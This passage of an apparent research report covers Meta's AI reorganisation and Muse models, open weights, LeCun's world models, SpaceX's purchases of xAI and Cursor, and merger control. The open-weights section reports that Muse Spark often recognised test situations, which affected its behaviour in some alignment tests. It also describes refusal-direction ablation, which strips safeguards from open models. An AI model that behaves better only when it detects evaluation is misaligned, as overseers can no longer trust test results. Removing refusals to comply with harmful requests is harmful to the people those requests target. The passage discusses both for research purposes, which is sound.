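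Two months later Meta cut about 600 jobs in FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams, but spared TBD Lab. Wang argued that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. He may well be right, but if Bosworth's diagnosis is right, Meta had suffered from too little exploration and was now cutting FAIR, which did most of it. TBD Lab could do its own exploration, though its researchers would be under pressure to finish the next model, much as the Llama 3 team had been.

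In March 2026 Meta created another organisation, for applied AI engineering, under Maher Saba, who reports to Bosworth rather than to Wang. Kahn reports that many people saw this as Zuckerberg hedging his bets, but the hedge looks weak. An internal memo described the new group as a "data engine" for improving Meta's models, so it complements Wang's laboratory and would be of little use if that laboratory chose the wrong approach. Weiss reports that some of the engineers Meta moved to the new group found the data collection mind-numbing.

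### Muse Spark against its rivals

Wang's team spent nine months rebuilding Meta's model design, training data and software. The team delayed its first model after it fell short of rivals in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026). Meta released the model on 8 April 2026 as Muse Spark, its first reasoning model. People could use it in Meta's own products, and a few selected partners had access through an API.

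Muse Spark put Meta back among the leading developers, though not in first place. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 57 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 53 and Muse Spark with 52. *Life After Llama*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Muse Spark scored 47 on the same company's coding index, against 57 for GPT-5.4. It used far fewer tokens on the main index, about 59 million compared with 116 million for GPT-5.4 and 158 million for Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web reports a much larger gap on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, where Muse Spark scored 42.5 and both leaders scored about 76. In Meta's own tests, it did best on difficult health questions, for which more than 1,000 physicians helped prepare training data.

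Meta also claimed that the new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute. If that is right, the rebuild improved Meta's models at least as much as pooling ten equal compute budgets would have, which cuts the reducible loss by about 30 percent under the Chinchilla formula. But Meta measured the gain against a model that had missed several advances, so part of it must have come from catching up with methods that other laboratories already used. Meta could probably have adopted some of those methods without reorganising.

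Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, published on 9 July, claimed major gains in coding and in using tools and computers. Weiss points out that Meta compared this version with older OpenAI and Anthropic models rather than their latest, and that those companies' three newest flagships (Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6) all beat it on an outside coding leaderboard. Version 1.2 followed by early August, when the head of Artificial Analysis ranked Meta ahead of Google. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) did compare the model with recent rivals, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Meta held back version 1.3's most intensive reasoning mode until it had finished more safety tests.

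A larger model, Muse Wonder, came out on 12 October. Its strongest version, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. It tied with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for second place, behind Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. The ordinary version scored 52, the same as Muse Spark in April, but Artificial Analysis had revised its index in between, so the two scores aren't comparable. Muse Wonder Full probably didn't hold second place for long, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 the next month.

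Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) also offers some evidence about the benefits of a larger training run. Meta tested Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort, both on the kinds of task it had trained them for and on kinds it had not. At equal scores on the familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones. Meta attributes this to Muse Wonder Full's larger and stronger base model. Such breadth would be a good reason to pool compute, because ordinary benchmarks may miss it. However, the two models differed in more than size, and Meta chose the tasks.

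Meta went from a widely criticised model to joint second place in 18 months. Consolidation may have helped, but the company also hired many leading researchers and planned to raise its capital spending from $72 billion in 2025 to $115–135 billion in 2026. Even so, Bosworth told Kantrowitz that Meta was renting models from some of its competitors.

### Which weights Meta publishes

Meta said in April that it hoped to open future versions of Muse Spark. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that anyone may download, change and sell under the Apache 2.0 licence. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls the release a "partial return" to openness. Zuckerberg promised the same day to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. In October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which seems to be version 1.2 with extra safety training.

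| Model | Released in 2026 | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Meta's products and selected partners | Withheld |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | API | Withheld |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Free download | Published, Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | API and Meta's coding tool | Withheld |
| Muse Wonder | October | API and Meta's coding tool | Withheld |
| Muse Wonder Full | October | Subscribers to Meta's coding tool | Withheld |
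| Muse Spark Open | October | Free download and outside hosts | Published, limited commercial terms |
| Muse Ember | November | API | Withheld |

Muse Glimmer is a by-product of the flagship Muse Spark rather than a separate line of research. Meta trained it mainly by logit distillation from the larger model, according to Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model*. The small model learns from the probabilities that the large one gives to possible next tokens, which carry much more information than the token it picks. Meta also used a flagship, Muse Wonder Full, to help train Muse Ember, a cheap model for repetitive tasks, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026).

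Muse Spark Open is a much bigger concession. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as suitable for long programming jobs. But Meta published it three days after launching the stronger, closed Muse Wonder. Outsiders got Meta's best released model with Llama, but now they get one that Meta has already replaced, which adds to the general lag of open-weight models behind closed ones.

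Meta changed course twice within a year, first withholding Muse Spark's weights and then returning to open weights with Muse Spark Open. The Next Web thought Meta closed Muse Spark to keep its technical advances from rivals while it caught up. Competition from China probably explains much of the return. Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai had become the leading suppliers of open-weight models, and ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) presents Muse Spark Open as Meta's answer. A company also gives up less by publishing an older model when it has a better one to sell. Since Wang's unit made both the closed and the open releases, consolidation alone can't explain why Meta withheld the weights, though it did leave the decision to fewer people.

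### What researchers can do with the weights

A researcher using a paid interface sends text to a model and gets text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. A researcher who has the weights can record the numbers inside the network as it runs, and change them to see what happens. They can also retrain the model and keep an exact copy, so that others can repeat the experiment after the company withdraws the original.

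This kind of access is needed to judge how well Muse Spark's test results predict its behaviour in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised test situations more often than any other model it had examined, Kahn reports. Meta investigated and found early evidence that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in a small share of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. Meta decided that this was no reason to delay the release. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

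Someone with the weights could study this directly. They would give the model many prompts that look like tests and many that look like ordinary use, and record its activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. At a chosen layer, they would average the activations h for each group and subtract:

d = mean of h on test-like prompts − mean of h on ordinary prompts

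If d captures the model's recognition of a test, they can scale it to length one, call the result u, and remove that component from every activation as the model runs:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

Then they would repeat the safety tests. If the model behaved worse, its awareness of being tested had probably been improving its score. They would also have to remove some unrelated directions to check that they hadn't simply damaged the model.

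Andy Arditi and colleagues used this technique in 2024 to study why chat models refuse harmful requests. In 13 open-weight models, including several Llama models, they found a single direction that largely controlled refusal. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Until October, only Meta could run such an experiment on Muse Spark. Outsiders can now run it on Muse Spark Open, but the results may not apply to the closed versions because the open model had extra safety training. The model's size is another obstacle. Meta says that two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can run it, but they must hold a compressed copy, because the weights would take about 1,600 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. Retraining the whole model by the standard method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 13,000 gigabytes.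 Most university groups would have to adjust only a small part of the model or use Muse Glimmer instead.

The refusal experiment also gives a reason to withhold weights. Anyone who downloads a model can use the same method to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. This matters little for a weak model but much more for one that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Meta could avoid that danger by letting chosen researchers study the activations of its closed models on its own computers, but it would then be selecting the people who check its work.

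### FAIR after the cuts

FAIR still publishes models, now mostly for science. At a meeting it held in October 2026, it released a faster version of its Universal Model for Atoms, which simulates molecules and materials. Meta's *Advancing Science Together* (2026) reports that researchers working with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Riverside, used models from this family to identify many crystal forms of drug molecules without further training. FAIR also presented ATLAS, a library of 26 mathematics textbooks translated into Lean, with more than 45,000 computer-checked definitions and results. Both are specialised tools, like those that remained in use alongside general models in Olympiad mathematics.

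Outside groups continue to build on FAIR's open vision models. A team at the University of Pittsburgh is using two of them, DINOv3 and SAM 3, in a robot that it hopes will help disabled people eat. So openness has lasted best in fields where Meta has no flagship product to protect. The open models are valuable to chemists and roboticists, but they don't replace what language researchers lost when Meta withheld the weights of its best models.

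Meta's wider research leadership seems more interested in near-term uses. In June 2026 Meta appointed Dawn Song, a computer scientist known for her work on security, as vice-president of AI research. Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, reports that she wants agents to be "economically valuable" and considers many benchmarks irrelevant.

### LeCun's case against language models

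LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. He had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-like intelligence, while Meta spent more and more on them. In July 2026 he told a conference in Paris that language models were a dead end and that he had left to build world models, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

Part of LeCun's argument is about data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. LeCun has pointed out that this is about as much as all the text used to train the largest language models, yet those models still lack a small child's grasp of how objects move and fall. The comparison is only suggestive, because most of those bytes add little to what the child saw a moment earlier.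 But visual data won't run short as web text is doing.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Predicting every pixel of the next second of video is wasteful, because much of it, such as the movement of leaves, is unpredictable and unimportant. A JEPA model instead uses an encoder f to turn the visible part of a scene, x, and the hidden or future part, y, into short numerical summaries. A predictor g then tries to get from one summary to the other, and training reduces the error

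‖g(f(x)) − f(y)‖²

If f gives every scene the same summary, the error in this formula is zero even though the model has learned nothing, so designers have to add something that keeps the summaries different. When the predictor also takes a robot's possible actions into account, the system can compare their likely results and choose an action.

LeCun's group had already made progress on this at Meta. In 2025 FAIR trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The resulting system could make robot arms pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. These were simple tasks, and later evidence is mixed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes preprints from LeCun's circle that contain a proof in favour of JEPA's training target but also report that current models are still brittle.

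Language models have improved quickly in mathematics and programming. This counts against any claim that they can't do serious reasoning, though LeCun's claim is narrower. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports that in September he told students in Paris that such models were "not a viable path" to systems with an intelligence like ours, and that a better system would model what lies behind the words. Olympiad medals don't show whether he is right, and his view could deserve funding even if it is unlikely to be correct, because most frontier developers are making closely correlated bets on language models.

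LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to pursue world models. That is less than one percent of what Meta planned to spend on infrastructure and equipment in 2026, though early JEPA experiments need far less computing power than a flagship language model. Michael Rabbat, a co-founder who worked on V-JEPA 2 at FAIR, said the company was still doing research and gave no product plans or timetable, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Saudi newspaper *Okaz*.

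The JEPA line therefore moved out of Meta, along with its best-known advocate and at least one other senior researcher. The work is now independent of Meta's product plans but no longer has access to Meta's computing budget, and it depends heavily on AMI Labs. Computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, already offers a world model called Marble, and Google has Genie. Both generate environments for people to explore, whereas JEPA is designed to leave out most of the visible detail.

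## Mergers between AI companies: SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

Google, OpenAI and Meta mostly reorganised laboratories they already owned. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX instead bought two other companies in 2026: the AI developer xAI and Cursor, which makes software for programmers. Merging companies requires more people's consent than reorganising one, because shareholders have to accept the price and competition authorities may object. Suppliers can also withdraw, as OpenAI threatened to do once Cursor belonged to Musk.

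### SpaceX and xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023. The company developed the Grok models, built the Colossus data centre in Memphis and bought the social network X in 2025. SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, giving 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, according to SlashGear's *SpaceX Acquires xAI*. *Codex app bypasses Cursor, VS Code on Mac* puts xAI's value at $250 billion and SpaceX's at $1 trillion. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, notes that Musk was chief executive of both companies, so the price wasn't negotiated between independent parties.

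Musk justified the merger by pointing to the shortage of electricity. In a memo quoted by Scientific American, he wrote that AI depends on data centres on the ground, which need "immense amounts of power and cooling". SpaceX would put solar-powered data centres in orbit, using up to a million satellites. Built In's *Is SpaceX’s xAI Acquisition a Moonshot or a Bailout?* reports that Musk told staff space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. That timetable looks optimistic because cooling is difficult in a vacuum, where heat can leave only as radiation. A flat radiator at 27 °C gives off at most about 920 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiator.

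Money is a more convincing reason for the merger. xAI was spending heavily to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and *xAI Blasts Off* lists richer financing first among the merger's benefits to xAI. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion when it went public in June, according to Geo News' *Musk makes first purchase after becoming trillionaire* (2026). That is about four times the company's capital spending in 2025, which The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* puts at $20.7 billion, with AI taking the largest share. SpaceX had no language-model research to close, so the merger left xAI's research in place and gave it a much richer owner.

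### SpaceX and Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, made by the San Francisco start-up Anysphere. Users can choose among models from several developers, but Cursor relied mainly on OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sold competing coding agents. Even so, The Decoder reports that its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in February 2026 to $3 billion by the end of April.

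On 21 April SpaceX and Cursor announced that they would train models together. Under the agreement, SpaceX could buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). On 16 June, days after its stock-market debut, SpaceX chose to buy. It completed the purchase on 14 August, again paying in shares. Waiting made the deal cheaper for SpaceX's existing shareholders, because $60 billion was almost 5 percent of the company's value in February but little more than 2 percent of the $2.64 trillion that Fortune (2026) reported in June.

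SpaceX had the computing power that Cursor lacked. In a post quoted by The American Bazaar, SpaceX described Colossus as equivalent to a million of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that SpaceX had enough computing power to rent some to Anthropic and Google. But few businesses used Grok, and xAI had lost dozens of engineers and data-training staff. Cursor had business customers and a team that knew how to build coding tools.

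Cursor also had data that nobody can collect from the web, because it can record which suggestions programmers accept. In September 2025 it explained how it used those decisions to train its autocomplete model. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25 percent chance of accepting it. Training gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

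0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when the chance that the user accepts it is above 25 percent, so training discourages weak suggestions. Cursor reported that the new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. A developer with few users can't get much feedback of this kind, even if it has a million chips.

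The companies released their first joint model, Grok 4.5, on 8 July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Musk called it "an Opus-class model", after Anthropic's Claude Opus, and a company chart put it ahead of Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. Both claims are the developer's own. Musk sounded less satisfied when he first addressed Cursor's staff, where his message was "Grok Is Falling Behind", according to the headline of The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*.

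Grok 4.5 came out five weeks before SpaceX owned Cursor, so the two companies had already combined their chips, data and staff under a contract, although they expected to merge. Ownership gave SpaceX Cursor's revenue and kept the start-up from taking its data and engineers to another developer.

The purchase may also have reduced the variety of models. Cursor had been developing its own models, including Composer 2, which it built on an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. It has less reason to do this now that its owner has a flagship model to promote.

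### OpenAI's threat to cut off Cursor

On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX completed the purchase, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Twitter (now X) had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI added that it was accountable for how customers used its next model, Astra, and it refused to give Cursor any future models.

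The violation was distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. OpenAI had good reason to worry about it. DeepSeek's experiments had shown how much a model can gain by imitating a stronger one, and SpaceX might have been able to use Cursor to collect many of OpenAI's answers to programming questions, along with users' reactions to them.

OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since Cursor competes with Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision "turns model access into a competitive instrument". Either motive would have led to the same notice, so we can't tell from the notice which mattered more. The immediate damage to Cursor would have been small. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled about 5 percent of user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End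 Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts.

OpenAI reversed its plan to cut Cursor off. It extended the November deadline and announced a new agreement on 2 December, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. SpaceX had just changed Cursor's name to Grok Build, and the tool now offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, the agreement has stronger protections on the use of models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms. Cursor's main loss seems to have been about three months without Astra in its standard service.

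The reversal suggests that better contracts and technical controls could resolve at least part of OpenAI's distrust. But the same problem will recur whenever a developer buys a company that sells its rivals' models. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding start-up Windsurf, Anthropic had sharply cut Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

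### Licence-and-hire deals

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the start-up. Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection became the model for later deals. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, who was also a Microsoft director. The start-up trained its own language models and offered a friendly chatbot called Pi. It had raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from Microsoft, Nvidia and others, but had few ways to earn money.

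Microsoft hired Suleyman to lead a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees followed them. Microsoft then reportedly paid about $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models, and about $30 million more for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to pay its investors, who reportedly got back 1.1 to 1.5 times their investment. Inflection still owned its technology and could license it to others. Under a new chief executive, it turned to selling AI systems to businesses.

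Microsoft got Inflection's team and the investors got their money, much as in an ordinary acquisition. But Microsoft bought no shares, didn't take on Inflection's debts or legal troubles, and didn't have to wait for a merger review before the staff moved. The effect on research was close to that of a takeover, because Inflection stopped competing to build the strongest general models.

| Deal | Date | Reported payment | Who moved | What stayed behind |
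|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million | Two founders and most staff | The company, its models and a new business plan |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Two founders and about 30 researchers | A popular chatbot app and most staff |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 staff | The coding product and about 250 staff |

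Google's deal with Character.AI brought back Noam Shazeer, who had left Google to found the start-up, but he moved to OpenAI less than two years later. People hired through a licence-and-hire deal can leave again, so such a deal concentrates expertise less permanently than buying a data centre concentrates compute. After the deal, Character.AI relied more on other developers' models and stopped trying to build frontier models of its own.

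Windsurf was split between two companies. OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion, but the deal lapsed, and Google hired Windsurf's leaders the same day. The remaining employees spent the weekend without most of the people who had led the product's development. Three days after Google's hires, another start-up, Cognition, bought the product, the brand and the rest of the company.

Meta's stake in Scale AI served a similar purpose, and such deals have grown larger. In December 2025 Nvidia reportedly agreed to pay about $20 billion to license chip designs from the start-up Groq and hire its leaders.

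### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed a different kind of deal, the purchase of Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers publish open-weight models and data, and maintains widely used software for running and training models. It competes little with the frontier developers, but researchers at rival companies and universities all depend on it.

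Nvidia is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue, which The Information put at $150 million shortly before the sale. SpaceX paid about 20 times revenue for Cursor, which was growing very fast. Nvidia presumably values Hugging Face's position more than its income. If most open-weight models run well on Nvidia's chips at release, developers have less reason to try chips from AMD or Google. Data on which models people download from Hugging Face would also help Nvidia predict what customers will want from its next chips.

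Nvidia promised to leave Hugging Face open, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*. Part of this promise needs little trust, because Hugging Face has published its main software library under a licence that lets anyone copy and continue it, so a hostile change would probably lead to an independent version. The website would be much harder to replace, because its value comes from having nearly everyone's models in one place, and somebody has to pay to store and deliver them.

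Nvidia could also keep every model free to download and still favour its own products, for example by fixing faults on Nvidia chips first or ranking its own models highest in search results. Outsiders can check some of this by measuring how long new models take to work on rival chips, and whether that delay grows after the purchase. A binding commitment to equal support, with an outside monitor, would be worth more than a general promise of openness.

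### How merger control applies

Competition authorities usually ask whether a deal counts as a merger and, if it does, whether it would substantially weaken competition. The first question is hard to answer for a licence-and-hire deal, because the start-up survives and nobody buys its shares.

In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could review Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team as a merger. British merger law covers cases in which two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and an enterprise can be part of a business. The CMA reasoned that Microsoft had acquired more than individual workers. It had taken on a team with shared know-how and gained access to the technology the team had built, and could use both to continue much of Inflection's work. The deal also met the legal threshold for size.

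The CMA then cleared the deal without an in-depth investigation. Pi had a very small share of British chatbot use and had struggled to keep its users. The CMA also found that Inflection's models put little competitive pressure on Microsoft, even though Inflection had promoted their emotional intelligence. This reasoning is sound for the products on sale in 2024 but less suited to research, where a small laboratory matters because it might find something the leaders have missed. An authority can't easily estimate that chance, and a failing start-up might have lost its team anyway.

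The deal counted as a merger in three places but got a full competition assessment in only one. Elsewhere in Europe, the German competition authority agreed that it was a merger, but lacked jurisdiction because Inflection did so little business in Germany. Seven EU countries asked the European Commission to examine the deal, but withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that countries can't refer mergers they have no power to review themselves.

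The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied partnerships, which are looser ties than mergers. It ordered five companies to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* in January 2025. The cloud companies had received rights to shares or revenue and some say in the developers' decisions. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services.

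The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, and harder for the partners to switch suppliers. They could also give the cloud companies confidential information about a competitor's technology. For example, Google builds Gemini and also sells chips to Anthropic, so it can partly see a rival's training plans. The report did not find that any partnership broke the law, and the commissioners disagreed about how much its evidence supported.

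Musk already controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so their 2026 merger removed little independence that an antitrust authority could protect. The Cursor deal, also in 2026, joined separate companies, which agreed in advance on what would happen if regulators objected. SpaceX would have paid Cursor $4 billion if the deal had failed on antitrust grounds, according to w.media's *SpaceX exercises option to acquire Cursor for US$ 60 billion*.

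SpaceX completed the purchase 59 days after announcing it. American law requires companies to notify the authorities of large mergers and then wait, usually for 30 days. An in-depth investigation often takes most of a year, so the short interval suggests that the authorities found no reason for one. They don't normally publish their reasons for letting a deal through, so outsiders have no explanation comparable to the CMA's decision.

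In a standard review, a competition authority would consider whether SpaceX might use Cursor to disadvantage rival models, for example by making Grok the default. OpenAI's notice shows that a merger can also reduce choice if a rival supplier withdraws because it doesn't trust the new owner. The authority would find it hard to blame the merging companies for their competitor's decision, but programmers would still lose the supplier's models.

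Nvidia has more reason to expect a long review. In 2020 it agreed to buy Arm, which licenses chip designs to much of the industry, and promised to keep serving Nvidia's competitors. The FTC sued to stop the deal in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm's technology and confidential information against those competitors, and Nvidia abandoned it two months later. Hugging Face also supplies Nvidia's competitors, but much of its software is free to copy, unlike Arm's designs, so the case against this purchase is weaker.

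### Merging on safety grounds

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so OpenAI could keep the promise without a merger, by lending staff or computing power. OpenAI still linked to the Charter from its website in August 2026.

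OpenAI has never invoked the clause, and the wording helps explain why. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is safe enough and what counts as AGI. It also has to conclude that the rival will reach AGI "before we do", although the lead among frontier developers can change within weeks. If two companies each think they have a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years, each can regard itself as the project that deserves help. Investors in either company would have reason to object to an agreement to stop competing, and competition authorities might question it.

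The promise also depends on trust between the companies, which has declined as they have grown. For three months, OpenAI would not sell Cursor access to Astra because Musk owned Cursor. Assisting a rival's AGI project would mean sharing much more than paid access to a finished model.

OpenAI's board came closest to a merger in November 2023. After dismissing Sam Altman on 17 November, the directors approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about replacing Altman and combining the two companies. The Information and Reuters reported within days that Amodei had declined. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, described the talks under oath in 2025. He recalled a call with Anthropic's leaders and said that he had been very unhappy about the idea, that other directors were more supportive, and that it failed because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He didn't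 know which side had made the first contact.

It is also unclear how much safety motivated the board. Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over differences about safety, which could have made him attractive to the directors. But they also urgently needed a chief executive, and no published merger plan explains their aims.

By then, OpenAI's board had little to offer Anthropic in a merger. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned, which would have left Anthropic with a company that had lost most of its researchers. Microsoft had promised jobs to all the employees, so it might have acquired most of OpenAI's team without buying the company, as it did with Inflection four months later. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and most of the directors who had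 dismissed him left the board.

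## Proposals for a single government-backed AGI project

The 2023 merger talks between OpenAI's board and Anthropic ended within days. A government could go further by merging the leading AGI projects or shutting down all but one. People who propose this often point to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It put bomb research under one command but pursued several methods to the end.

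### The Manhattan Project

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235 (U-235), and a uranium bomb needs metal that is mostly U-235. The rest is nearly all uranium-238, which reacts chemically in the same way, so engineers had to separate the two by their slight difference in mass. They built plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for three methods. S-50 used thermal diffusion, in which the lighter form of a uranium compound gathers near the hot wall of a column and rises. K-25 used gaseous diffusion, pumping the compound as a gas through barriers with tiny pores, which the lighter molecules cross a little faster. Y-12 used electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms and the lighter ones curve more sharply.

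The project's leaders at first saw each method as a way to make bomb material by itself, but from March 1945 they ran the three plants in series.

| Stage | Method | U-235 after this stage | Uranium containing 1 kg of U-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | None | 0.71% | 141 kg |
| S-50 | Thermal diffusion | 0.89% | 112 kg |
| K-25 | Gaseous diffusion | About 23% | 4.3 kg |
| Y-12 | Electromagnetic separation | About 89% | 1.1 kg |

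S-50 barely changed the concentration, but it left the next plant with about a fifth less material to process, as the last column shows, ignoring losses. The plants ran as a full series only late in the war. The National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium* gives K-25's output as 1.1, 7 or 23 percent, depending on how much of the plant was running, and the K-25 Atomic History Center's *POWER HOUSE AREA / S-50* puts it at only 1.1 percent in April 1945. Early that year, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Y-12 was getting only small amounts from the other two plants. By one estimate, S-50 made the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb available about a week sooner.

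The Manhattan Project nearly missed thermal diffusion. Philip Abelson developed the method for uranium at the US Naval Research Laboratory, but President Roosevelt had ordered the army-run project to exclude the navy. In early 1943 the project's scientific committee rejected the method because a plant that used it to make bomb-grade uranium would cost about $75 million and deliver nothing before 1946. One adviser, Eger Murphree, suggested using it only for the first part of the enrichment, and the committee rejected that too. The navy kept funding Abelson's work. In 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, heard about it and realised that feeding slightly enriched uranium into the Y-12 plant would raise its output. Leslie Groves, the army general in charge of the project, approved the S-50 thermal diffusion plant that June and later regretted not having started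 sooner. This fits Nelson's argument for parallel research and is awkward for advocates of a single project, because thermal diffusion survived on navy funding that the project didn't control.

Some of this carries over to AI, since developers also combine different methods in successive stages of training. But all three plants made the same product, and engineers could measure its quality as a single percentage. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a language model and a world model would work better together. The Manhattan Project also had few existing efforts to merge, although Britain had begun its own bomb research. An AGI project would have to absorb companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, and their researchers can leave, as many at Google and Meta have done.

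### What people have proposed

The best-known proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission wanted leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies to receive multiyear contracts and funding, and their supplies to get the highest defence priority. These measures are less drastic than the name suggests, since Congress could adopt all of them and still leave several companies competing.

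A "CERN for AI" would be a laboratory run jointly by many countries, like the particle-physics centre near Geneva. Proposals range from a laboratory for safety research to a single worldwide AGI project. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, argues that a joint AGI project would need massive public funding, might take a long time to set up, and would struggle to keep secrets with staff from all over the world. It also wouldn't stop countries and companies from running their own projects unless they made a binding agreement to give them up. As a compromise, an AI laboratory could pool its processors but keep rival research teams. CERN's physicists share one accelerator in a similar way, but two separate teams, ATLAS and CMS, built their own detectors on it, and each found the Higgs boson in 2012.

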